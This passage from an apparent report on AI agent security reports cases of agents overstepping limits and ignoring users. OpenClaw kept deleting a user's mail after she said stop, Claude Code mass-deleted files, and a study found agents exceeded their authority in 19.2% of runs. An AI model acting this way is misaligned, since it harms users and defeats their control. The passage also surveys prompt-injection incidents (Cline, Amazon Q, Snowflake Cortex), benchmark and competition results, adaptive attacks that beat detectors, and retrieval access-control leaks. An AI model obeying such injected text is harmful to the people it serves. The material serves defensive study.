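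Khan published his findings on 9 February. Within half an hour, Cline removed the sorting agent, and it also began replacing its keys. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, reports that the company deleted the wrong key for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program. On 17 February someone used the key that still worked to publish a version of the program that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

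Cline took about eight hours to replace that version. Users who installed it received a program they had not asked for, but no malicious code. The Hacker News (2026) quoted Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, a software security company, as saying the overall impact was considered low, partly because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service.

The injected title probably led to the theft of the key. Bargury is highly confident that it did, although he could not recover the program that the title led the agent to run, so part of the chain is inferred. He thinks the intruder was a bug hunter making a point, because the same account had recently probed a test repository that the software company New Relic had opened to bug hunters. Khan found signs of a poisoned cache in Cline's nightly jobs from the days after the issue appeared, but thought it unclear whether the intruder had entered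 through the sorting agent.

Cline has since stopped its release jobs from using the cache and replaced its long-lived npm keys with a system that ties each release to a particular build. Rizwan concluded that letting a model use a shell while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

An attacker added code to Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that runs inside the editor VS Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system held a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. The attacker used the token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process shipped it to users in version 1.84.0.

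According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the code was meant to start Amazon's command-line agent on the developer's machine and prompt it to wipe the machine and the developer's cloud resources. The agent would have run shell commands with whatever access the developer had. The attack needed no private data.

The code reached real users, but AWS found that a syntax error had kept it from running and that it had changed nothing in customers' systems. The company revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the hacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's AI "security theater".

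This case is weak evidence about prompt injection, because someone who can add code to a program on developers' machines can delete files there with ordinary commands, without a model. The prompt would also have arrived in software the user had chosen to install, so a defence that treats only emails and web pages as untrusted would have missed it.

Coding agents are also vulnerable to the simpler kind of attack. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged injection problems in Amazon Q and in Kiro, another of its coding tools. The problems arose when the agent opened a malicious file during a chat, and they involved commands that could run without the developer's approval. In March 2026 Willison described a similar demonstration by the security company PromptArmor. A user asked Snowflake's Cortex agent to review a GitHub repository, and instructions at the bottom of the README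 led the agent to download and run the attacker's program. Snowflake has fixed that flaw.

### Deletions without an attacker

Agents also destroy data when nobody attacks them. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent appears to have lost her approval rule when it condensed its context to make room. It started deleting mail and continued after she told it to stop. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

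TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a larger loss, though the evidence is a single Reddit post that has since disappeared. A developer said Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds after he asked it to rebuild a copy of a project. The existing script could not refresh the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own clean-up script, but the script's safeguard for linked folders did not protect the folders nested inside them. The deletions also damaged the project's version history, from which he might otherwise have restored the files.

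Neither account involves hostile text, so these are not cases of prompt injection, but they show the same excess of authority. Yue wanted suggestions, and her agent was able to delete mail. If it had only been able to suggest deletions, neither a forgotten rule nor instructions in a stranger's email could have made it delete anything. A filter for injected instructions would have protected only against the stranger's email.

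SmarterArticles also reports a study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University that put agents through thousands of test runs. The agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of the runs. This figure measures how often agents overstep while trying to do their job, not how often an attacker can make them do so.

### Common features and the question of frequency

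In the four simpler cases, the attackers used legitimate channels and needed little more than a phone number, an email address or a username. As in the coat fraud, the credentials were valid, and nobody had to break into Stripe, Google Home or Instagram.

The cases differ in who triggers the agent. With Gemini and Comet, the attacker has to wait for the victim to ask about a calendar or an inbox. Meta's support bot and Cline's sorting agent responded whenever a stranger wrote to them. An attacker could therefore try again immediately, and no user was in the conversation to notice anything odd. Bargury found that the intruder at Cline opened and closed several more issues over the next three days.

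These two agents were also the ones attackers used to reach real users, if Bargury is right about Cline. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but this is the result one would expect if easy, repeated attempts make up for a low success rate.

Staged demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, because researchers choose their targets and usually publish the attempts that worked. Some researchers also work for companies that sell defences. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days in July 2026. That count depends on how many teams were looking for weaknesses, so it could rise even if criminals made fewer attacks.

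Nassi and colleagues rated nearly all their attacks "very likely", but the rating measures how easy an attack is, not how many people attempt it or how often the model complies. It is based on the average of six scores from 0 to 3. The attacks scored 3 for needing only ordinary equipment, 3 for being possible at any time and 3 for taking less than a day to prepare. They scored 2 each for the skill required, the need to know the victim's email address and the need for a routine request from the user. The average is 2.5, just above the threshold of 2.4 for "very likely".

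Evidence from real attacks is thin. In December 2025, Willison wrote that there had still been no headline-grabbing cases of prompt injection causing real economic harm. The Instagram takeovers became public about six months later. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. In October, Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, described an attack that used AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for instructions. These reports suggest growing criminal interest but do not show how often such attacks occur.

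The small number of known victims may also be an undercount. An unauthorised coupon looks like any other coupon in the owner's account, and a person who finds a meeting missing from their calendar may assume they deleted it themselves. A company that discovers an attack may prefer not to disclose it. To estimate how often attacks succeed, researchers would need to know how many hostile messages agents read in ordinary use, including those that had no effect.

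## How often such attacks succeed

Researchers who attack agents to test them have published success rates from zero to nearly 100%. Much of that spread comes from what each test counts. Some rates are the share of single attempts that succeed, while others are the share of scenarios in which at least one of several attempts succeeds, which can be far higher for the same model. The rates also depend on the attackers' skill, what they know about the agent, and whether the tester has switched on the safeguards that normally surround the model.

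### Tests with fixed attacks

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, measured direct harm separately from data theft. It paired 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review tells the agent to book an appointment. Thirty of the instructions do direct harm through a single tool call, such as transferring money or unlocking a door. The other 32 steal data, which takes two calls, one to fetch private records and one to email them to the attacker.

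An agent running on GPT-4 carried out 14.7% of the direct-harm attacks and 31.9% of the theft attacks. The rates rose to 33.3% and 59.9% when the researchers began each attack instruction with a line telling the agent to ignore everything before it.

Direct harm took fewer steps than data theft but succeeded less often, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to the damage being more obvious. Without the extra line, the agent fetched the private data in 32.7% of the theft cases and emailed it in 97.7% of those. Theft was not the more successful attack on every model. Llama 2 70B, for example, complied with 91.9% of the direct-harm attacks and 80.4% of the thefts.

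These models are long out of date, and the test used one fixed wording, whereas a real attacker would leave out a line that made the attack less likely to work. The extra line lowered attack success rates against Claude 2 from 7.5% to 4.4% for direct harm and from 14.8% to 2.5% for theft, apparently because it made the attack easier for the model to detect.

InjecAgent gave its agents prepared tool results. In the same year, Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, which tests indirect injections on agents that act in a changing environment.

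*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) still uses fixed attacks, tested on two very small models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. In 16 runs, a tool's output contained an instruction to use a forbidden tool, and the undefended models named that tool in 15 of them. Wrapping the output in delimiters reduced this only to 11. In another test, the same kind of delimiters increased the number of runs in which the models leaked another customer's secret from 3 of 16 to 9. We can't infer much about the agents that companies deploy from so few runs on such small models, but the results are a reason not to assume that delimiters always help.

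### What the competition rates count

People competing for prizes test agents harder than a fixed list of attacks does. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, held in spring 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running on 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed in every type of scenario it faced.

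Each model's rate is the number of successes divided by the number of user sessions, so it combines beginners' first attempts with attacks that experts had refined many times. A low rate means that attackers needed many attempts, but they could still succeed.

The competition also included direct attacks by the user, which are closer to jailbreaking than to text hidden by a third party. On average, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect injections 27.1%. Indirect injections aimed at forbidden actions succeeded most often, at 36.8%, compared with 29.8% for those aimed at confidential information. The order was reversed for GPT-4 in InjecAgent, so neither kind of harm is reliably easier to cause.

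The organisers then replayed 4,700 selected winning attacks on 19 models. With one query per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten queries, the rate approached 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

In a later Gray Swan competition that used only indirect injections, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

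In most scenarios, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and also keep it out of the agent's final reply. In one, a marketing email tells an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user misses the deadline. The refund agent's attacker doesn't need to hide the action, because the agent's reply goes to the attacker. The more relevant figure for that agent is how often the models took the harmful action at all, which was roughly 1% to 3% of attempts for the more robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

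In other respects, the contestants had an easier task than the coat buyer, because they could read the conversation before their injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve in a single turn, which is too strong because the rates average over all contestants and a skilled attacker could do better.

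### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testing a defence only against a fixed set of attacks can make it look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

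One of the methods was an automated search. A language model suggests wordings, software tries them on the defended system and scores the results, and the model rewrites the promising ones for another round. The search succeeded more than 95% of the time against two prompting defences that had held the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to as little as 1%. These defences were spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

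Detectors are separate models that screen text for injections. The search got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. In one successful injection, a supposed new company policy required staff to log each rescheduled meeting by deleting a tracking file. This reads as routine business, like the forged note from the returns desk, so a detector strict enough to stop it would also stop many legitimate messages.

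More than 500 people attacked defences in an online competition, and they succeeded in every case that Nasr and colleagues evaluated. On a selected subset of scenarios, the human attackers together succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 69% for the automated search.

These figures assume a determined attacker with a lot of computing power, who in some tests could also see the detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much effort it would take, so a rate of 96% is not the chance that a single malicious email succeeds.

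The results explain why tests with fixed prompts understate risk. A model or detector trained on published attacks may learn to recognise their wording without getting better at refusing new ones. Attackers have no reason to keep using wording that the defence already blocks.

Old attacks are also a poor test of new models. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, no attack that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. A tester who replays attacks collected from weak models could therefore report a success rate of zero for a strong model that is still vulnerable to new attacks.

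### Results for newer models

AI developers now publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that indirect injections by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded in 0.21% of queries, down from 3.77%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the same 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and cautions that such figures are not the probability of a breach in a live product.

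OpenAI also trained Astra against this kind of automated attacker. There is some reason to expect this training to work better than the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. They point out that, in image recognition, training has produced meaningful robustness only when it keeps generating new attacks against the model as it learns. But they add that this robustness covers only the kinds of attack used in training. The attackers used to score Astra are related to the one that trained it, so a person might still find an approach that GPT-Red never tried.

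*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results on a Gray Swan benchmark from Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. Against Opus 4.8, the chances were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

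GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate is 3.77% in OpenAI's test, which counted single queries from OpenAI's own attacker, and 20.0% in the Gray Swan test, which allowed 15 attempts, so the two figures are compatible. Similarly, Astra's 0.21% and Opus 5's 0.2% don't show that Astra is as robust as Opus 5, because the figures come from different attackers and scenarios.

Safeguards outside the model can change the success rate more than a new model does. Without safeguards, single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time when the model reasoned before acting, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the rate fell to 0.5%. With the safeguards on and reasoning off, no attack succeeded in the 129 test environments. A company that builds its own agent on Opus 4.8 does not necessarily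 get those safeguards, so the lower figures may not apply to it.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 also had no successful attacks against it across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. A sample of this size cannot rule out a small risk. If the true share of vulnerable scenarios were 2.3%, a test of 129 independent scenarios would still find none about 5% of the time. By the same calculation, the 720 failed attempts on Claude Code that Willison discussed are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who sent a hundred messages would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

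Developers would learn more from tests on finished products than from tests on simulated tools. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its injection competition several times in 2026, and a three-week public bug bounty targets production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in a real product.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

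Suppose each of the coat buyer's messages has a 1.5% chance of producing a refund, a figure within the range of harmful actions by the more robust models in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one refund from 100 messages is

1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

The attacker would have a 50% chance of getting at least one refund after 46 messages and a 95% chance after 199. If the shop did nothing to stop the attack, 100 messages would produce 1.5 refunds on average, worth £720 at £480 each.

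The table shows how far real attempts depart from independence. It compares published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 with the rates expected if each attempt had the same, independent chance of success as a single attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures are Gray Swan's results after 1, 10 and 100 strong attacks, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. They come from an earlier test, so they are not comparable with the figures for the other two models.

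| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

In every row, the attackers did worse than the formula predicts. A likely reason is that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. If half of all shops had agents that obeyed 3% of malicious messages, and the other half had agents that never did, the average rate would still be 1.5%. But 100 messages would succeed against only about 48% of shops, because repetition wouldn't help against the second half. A shop may not know which half it is in, and if its agent is one of the weak ones, 100 messages would give the attacker a 95% chance of success.

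The shop may also block the sender long before the hundredth message. Resending the same text may not help, since a model that refused it once will often refuse it again.

Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker, who can reuse a message that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, the attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The coat buyer might need dozens of messages to get the first refund, but at a 50% success rate, sending the successful message ten more times would bring in five more refunds on average, worth £2,400. Ten independent messages with a 1.5% success rate would bring in £72 on average.

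If the shop uses a widely available model, an attacker can also build a copy of the refund agent and test messages on it without alerting the shop. A message that works on the copy may also work on other shops' agents. In the competition, 63 nearly identical attacks, which told the model that it was in a simulation with a control panel, succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models.

For these reasons, the formula is better for showing how quickly small chances add up than for predicting the losses of a particular shop.

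### How much a better model helps

Attackers need more attempts against a more resistant model. If the shop switched to a model that cut the attack's success rate from 1.5% to 0.2% per message, the attacker would need 347 independent messages for an even chance of a refund, up from 46. Many casual fraudsters would give up, and the shop would have more time to notice the rest. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every detector they tried, still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, and the same argument applies to better models.

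Resistance to injection can also improve quickly. On the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker given 15 attempts was less than half as likely to beat Opus 5 as Opus 4.8. A shop that chooses a model with strong injection results is therefore much better off than one that ignores them. General ability is a poor guide to resistance. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to injection, and concluded that the model's family and training mattered more.

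The case against relying on the model is that a low success rate is an average over past attacks, while the shop's loss depends on the best attack someone finds next. Developers of earlier defences also measured rates near zero before anyone tried attacks adapted to those defences. The newer models have faced tougher tests, but OpenAI admitted in December 2025, according to The Decoder, that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A fraudster who uses software to write and send messages can send 347 almost as easily as 46, and the shop still loses £480 when one succeeds against the better model.

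## How retrieval fetches too much and access control fails to stop it

An agent can expose secrets even when nobody attacks it, because its searches often collect more text than the task needs and sometimes collect documents the person asking has no right to read. For example, the accounts clerk's agent needs two short passages from one contract to tell a supplier when an overdue invoice fell due. Its search may put ten or even fifty passages into the model's context, and many of them may come from contracts with other suppliers.

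### From a question to the model's context

Developers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Most systems search at least partly by meaning instead of matching keywords. For the clerk's contracts, the process that Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe would run like this:

1. Software splits each contract into chunks, which are passages of perhaps a few hundred words.
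2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The software stores the vectors in an index, with the text of each chunk and any labels, such as the department that owns the contract.
4. When the agent searches for the supplier's payment terms, the embedding model turns the query into a vector too, and the index returns the k chunks with the nearest vectors (the "top k").
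5. A reranker, a model that compares the query with each candidate more closely, picks the best few.
6. The application inserts those chunks into the model's context, next to the clerk's request.

A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

Here q is the query's vector and c is the chunk's. The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The formula doesn't account for permissions, so a confidential memo about a late-payment dispute may rank above the contract.

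The formula also has no cutoff for relevance. If k is 10 and only two chunks are relevant to the question, the index still returns the eight next nearest. A reranker can improve the selection, but it also passes on a fixed number of chunks unless the developer sets a minimum score.

Chunk size also matters. Mu and colleagues note that large chunks can scatter the model's attention, while small ones can break up the meaning of a passage. Large chunks also include more unrelated text. If the payment clause is just above a table of negotiated discounts, a large chunk will contain both.

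Steps 1 to 3 run before anyone asks a question, often on a schedule. The other steps run for each search, so permissions can change in between.

### Need, permission and retrieval

Let N be the chunks the task needs, P the chunks the requester may read, and R the chunks that reach the model's context. Over-fetching means that R contains chunks outside N, and an access violation means that R contains chunks outside P. The clerk's search shows that either can happen without the other.

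| What reaches the context | Over-fetching | Access violation |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's payment clause | No | No |
| The payment clause and other suppliers' prices, all open to the clerk | Yes | No |
| A letter that changed the due date, which only the company's lawyers may read | No | Yes |
| The payment clause and the finance director's salary | Yes | Yes |

Better search does not replace access control, because the lawyers' letter is exactly what the task needs and a more accurate search would be more likely to find it. Access control does not prevent over-fetching either, because the clerk can open the other suppliers' contracts herself, so their prices would pass any permission check.

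Text in an agent's context has not necessarily reached anyone. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines disclosure as releasing protected content, or letting someone reconstruct it, beyond what a policy permits. A policy might allow an agent to use a supplier's credit rating to decide whether to grant an extension without stating the rating.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 118 papers on defences for retrieval systems. Only 21 mainly measured disclosure, meaning whether a user received protected content or an attacker could reconstruct it. Others tested, for instance, whether the system blocked unauthorised documents or resisted planted ones. A vendor who says a system "protects" documents could therefore mean any of these.

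### The odds of collecting something sensitive

Suppose the index returns ten chunks, the clerk may read all of them, and the task needs two. Eight are surplus. Suppose also that 5% of the chunks open to the clerk are sensitive, meaning that they would harm the company if a competitor saw them. If each surplus chunk is an independent random draw from the permitted chunks, the chance that at least one of m surplus chunks is sensitive is

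1 − 0.95ᵐ

With eight surplus chunks, the chance that at least one is sensitive is about 34%. If the developer raises k to 50, there are 48 surplus chunks and the chance rises to about 91%. The average number of sensitive chunks in the context rises from 0.4 to 2.4.

An agent can reach similar probabilities with a small k, because it may search several times and its context keeps the earlier results. If five searches each added eight new surplus chunks, the chance of retrieving at least one sensitive chunk would be 87%.

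Passages from the same contract tend to be sensitive together, so real chunks are not independent draws. If the 48 surplus chunks came from twelve contracts, four from each, and every contract was either wholly sensitive or wholly harmless, the chance of fetching at least one sensitive chunk would fall to about 46%. But any search that fetched one would fetch at least four, and the average would still be 2.4 sensitive chunks per search.

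The surplus consists of the nearest neighbours of a question about payment terms, not a random sample, so it will probably include the terms the company agreed with other suppliers. For that question, 5% may be far too low.

### Why developers fetch broadly

Developers fetch broadly because a missing passage can make an answer wrong. If an amendment gave the supplier's customers another thirty days to pay, and the search returned only the original clause, the clerk would send the wrong date. She might notice that mistake quickly, but she would probably never notice an extra passage that the model ignored.

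There is some evidence that narrow retrieval can make answers worse. Liu and colleagues report an experiment in which the system dropped passages whose distance from the query fell outside a set range. The system copied less source text, but its ROUGE-L score, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, fell from 0.39 to 0.13.

Some questions also require several connected documents. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) cites earlier work on such questions in which retrieval that follows links between documents scored 86% for comprehensiveness, against 57% for plain vector search. Neither result shows that fifty chunks are better than ten for an ordinary question, but they explain why a developer who is judged only on the answers would choose a large k.

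### How access control fails

A document store normally checks who is asking before it opens a file. Retrieval copies the text into an index, where the store's checks do not automatically apply.

The software that builds the index has to read every contract, so the company gives it a service account (a login for a program instead of a person) with access to everything. If searches run under the same account, every request reaches the index with full access and nothing to show whether it came from the clerk, an intern or the finance director. The search service is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The application can prevent this by adding the requester's permissions to each search, but if a developer forgets to do so in one part of the program, anyone who uses that part can search the whole archive.

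Splitting documents into chunks can also remove their permissions. The document store attaches a list of permitted readers to each file, but each chunk is a new entry in a different database. If the import program copies the text without the list, later software can't check who is allowed to read the chunk. Copying the list helps only if it is precise enough. A board paper may contain both a public announcement and a confidential forecast, and a single list for the whole file will be too strict for one chunk or too loose for the other.

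Labels that were correct at import can go out of date. Suppose the index refreshes every Sunday, and on Monday the clerk moves from payroll to accounts. The document store removes her access to salary files at once, but the index still lists her as a payroll clerk for six days. Deleted text can also remain in an index. Liu and colleagues describe a study, *Ghost Vectors*, which found that vectors marked as deleted stayed in a common type of index until someone rebuilt it. An attacker with access to those vectors could recover some of the original wording, although the ROUGE-L score of 0.207 suggests the recovery was far from complete.

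Access control can also work correctly and still expose a file, because its owner shared it too widely. A manager might store a draft redundancy plan in a folder that everyone in the company can open. This may cause no trouble for years, because nobody knows the folder exists. Once an agent indexes the folder, an employee can find the draft just by asking what is planned for the department next year. No permission check can detect the problem, which is that the set P the computer enforces is larger than the one the manager intended.

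A software company that serves several customers, called "tenants", may keep all their chunks in a single index with a label for each tenant. A search that does not filter by the right tenant can then show one customer another's documents. The filter works when developers apply it. In Thornton's tests, a vector search that filtered by the user's tenant before looking for near neighbours returned no forbidden chunks.

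#### Filtering after the search

Some systems search the whole index first and discard the forbidden chunks afterwards. This keeps forbidden text out of the context if the software discards it in time, but it makes retrieval much less efficient. Suppose the clerk may read 2% of the chunks, and assume that permission is independent of how near a chunk is to the query. Of the ten nearest chunks, she could read 0.2 on average, and about 82% of searches would leave her with nothing. To return ten readable chunks, the system would have to fetch, on average,

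10 / 0.02 = 500 candidates

Even fetching 500 chunks would produce ten readable ones only slightly more than half the time. The system would need to fetch about 780 to get ten readable chunks in 95% of searches.

The assumption of independence can make the estimate of 500 candidates too high or too low. Most of the clerk's questions are about accounts, and she can probably read many of the accounting documents, so retrieving far fewer candidates might be enough. If she asks about salaries, she might not be allowed to read any of the nearest thousand chunks.

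About 490 of those 500 candidates are documents the clerk isn't allowed to see, and they pass through the application every time she asks a question. A reranker may process them, and a log may record them. A developer who sees too many empty results may also be tempted to loosen the filter.

Filtering after the model has read the text is worse than filtering before. A system prompt might tell the model not to mention salaries, or a program might scan the final answer for forbidden passages. Either way, the salaries are already in the context, and the agent may have used one in a tool call before it answers. Scanning for copied wording is also easy to get around. In a test by Liu and colleagues, such a filter stopped all copying of long passages, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

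### Following links across a knowledge graph

Thornton made the most detailed measurements of this kind of failure, in systems that combine vector search with a knowledge graph (a database of things, such as people, companies and computer systems, and the links between them). Vector search finds the first few chunks. The graph software then looks up the things those chunks mention, follows the links to other chunks that mention them, and adds those chunks to the context.

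In Thornton's example, an engineer at a company called Acme asks what one of its computer systems depends on. Vector search returns Acme's own documents, which the engineer is allowed to read. The graph leads from those documents to CloudCorp, a vendor that another tenant also uses, and from there to that tenant's confidential incident reports. Thornton calls this a "retrieval pivot".

The cause is that the graph software does not check permissions again when it moves from the CloudCorp entry to the next chunk. Each chunk is labeled with its tenant and sensitivity level, and the vector search enforces both. The CloudCorp entry has no such labels because it belongs to no single tenant, and the graph software can read the entire graph.

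Thornton tested the design on 1,000 invented business documents divided among four tenants, emails from the energy company Enron, and American companies' annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An item counted as forbidden if it belonged to another tenant or was too sensitive for the user. The test on the invented documents used 350 ordinary questions, such as a request to summarise the contract with a particular vendor.

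| Documents | Queries with a forbidden item | Forbidden items per query | All items per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented business documents | 334 of 350 (95.4%) | 16.0 | 110 |
| Enron emails | 139 of 200 (69.5%) | 7.1 | 45 |
| Annual reports | 17 of 200 (8.5%) | 0.4 | 39 |

Vector search alone returned ten chunks per query, none of them forbidden, in all three collections. When the graph was added, every leaked chunk was exactly two steps from a permitted one. The first step led to a shared node, and the second led to someone else's text.

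The things that tenants' documents shared were often mundane. Of the queries that leaked on the invented documents, 31% did so through an employee mentioned in several tenants' documents. In 52%, the link was something the software had extracted automatically, such as a date, a sum of money or a general term, rather than one of the people, vendors or systems that Thornton had planted as connections. In a separate test with deliberately probing questions, Thornton removed all the planted connections, and 93% of the queries still leaked. A company could not prevent these leaks by keeping a list of sensitive names.

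When Thornton replaced the original embedding model with a stronger one, the share of ordinary queries that leaked rose from 95.4% to 99.4%. The stronger model found more relevant chunks, which mentioned more things and so led to more documents belonging to others.

In this design, the number of items fetched also determined how often the missing access check caused a leak. About 93% of probing queries leaked with a limit of 100 graph items per query, about 66% with a limit of 50, and none with a limit of 25. A low limit only hides the fault, however, and a graph with a different shape might leak at 25. Checking each item's labels again before it entered the context removed every leak.

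These percentages come from constructed tests and are not estimates for real companies. The Enron "tenants" are departments of one firm, and software assigned the sensitivity levels by looking for keywords. It labelled 92% of the emails public, but an email from another department counted as forbidden whatever its label. The annual reports are public documents, and Thornton attached hypothetical restrictions to them. Thornton also describes the 200 Enron queries as half adversarial in one place and all ordinary in another. The tests do show that two kinds of search, each safe when used within its limits, can leak data when a developer connects them.

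Not everything in the context reached the answers. Thornton measured how far leaked names and other entities appeared in them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.32 for the invented documents, 0.13 for the Enron emails and 0.04 for the annual reports. No model scored above 0.07 on a measure of leaked facts. These results are somewhat reassuring for a system that only answers questions, but an agent keeps the forbidden text in its context, where it may affect a later tool call.

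A user who deliberately tries to extract information can get much more. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that targeted questions about the Enron emails produced 73.6% leakage of entities and 74% of relationships from one graph system, while plain retrieval leaked a negligible amount. The graph made no similar difference with a collection of healthcare records, so the risk depends heavily on the documents.

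### Tools that return whole records

Over-fetching can also happen in an ordinary lookup, without a search by meaning. Suppose the clerk's agent looks up the supplier's payment terms in the supplier register, through a tool that a developer built on the company's existing programming interface. The agent needs only one field, but the interface returns the whole record, which might have thirty fields, including the supplier's bank account, its credit rating, a contact's mobile number and staff notes about an old dispute.

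The accounts department's ordinary software may have fetched the same record for years without harm, because it displayed only four of the record's thirty fields. An agent has no screen layout to filter the record, so all thirty fields enter the model's context.

The same change can turn over-fetching into an access violation. If the company hid credit ratings from clerks only by leaving the ratings off their screen, and the interface still supplied them, an agent that calls the interface directly bypasses the restriction.

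Requests for lists return even more unneeded data. To find one overdue invoice, an agent might call a tool that returns a page of 100 invoices, each with a full supplier record attached. A tool that lets the model write its own database query offers more control, since the query could select a single column, but it could just as easily select every column in the table, and a database account with broad access would allow it.

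### Exposure inside one organisation

None of these failures requires a prompt injection. The employee who asks about next year's plans and receives the redundancy plan has asked an ordinary question. The plan contains no hidden instructions, and the model has answered from the documents it received, as its developer intended. Because the employee should not have seen the plan, the data has leaked as soon as the answer appears on their screen. An outside attacker would still need a way to get the data out.

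*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems, distinguishes leakage caused by a system's inner workings from deliberate manipulation. It found that many papers mention leakage but few state exactly which kind they guard against, whereas papers on attacks define their threats more clearly. A company that tests its agent only against published attacks could therefore miss a leak that any employee might trigger by accident.

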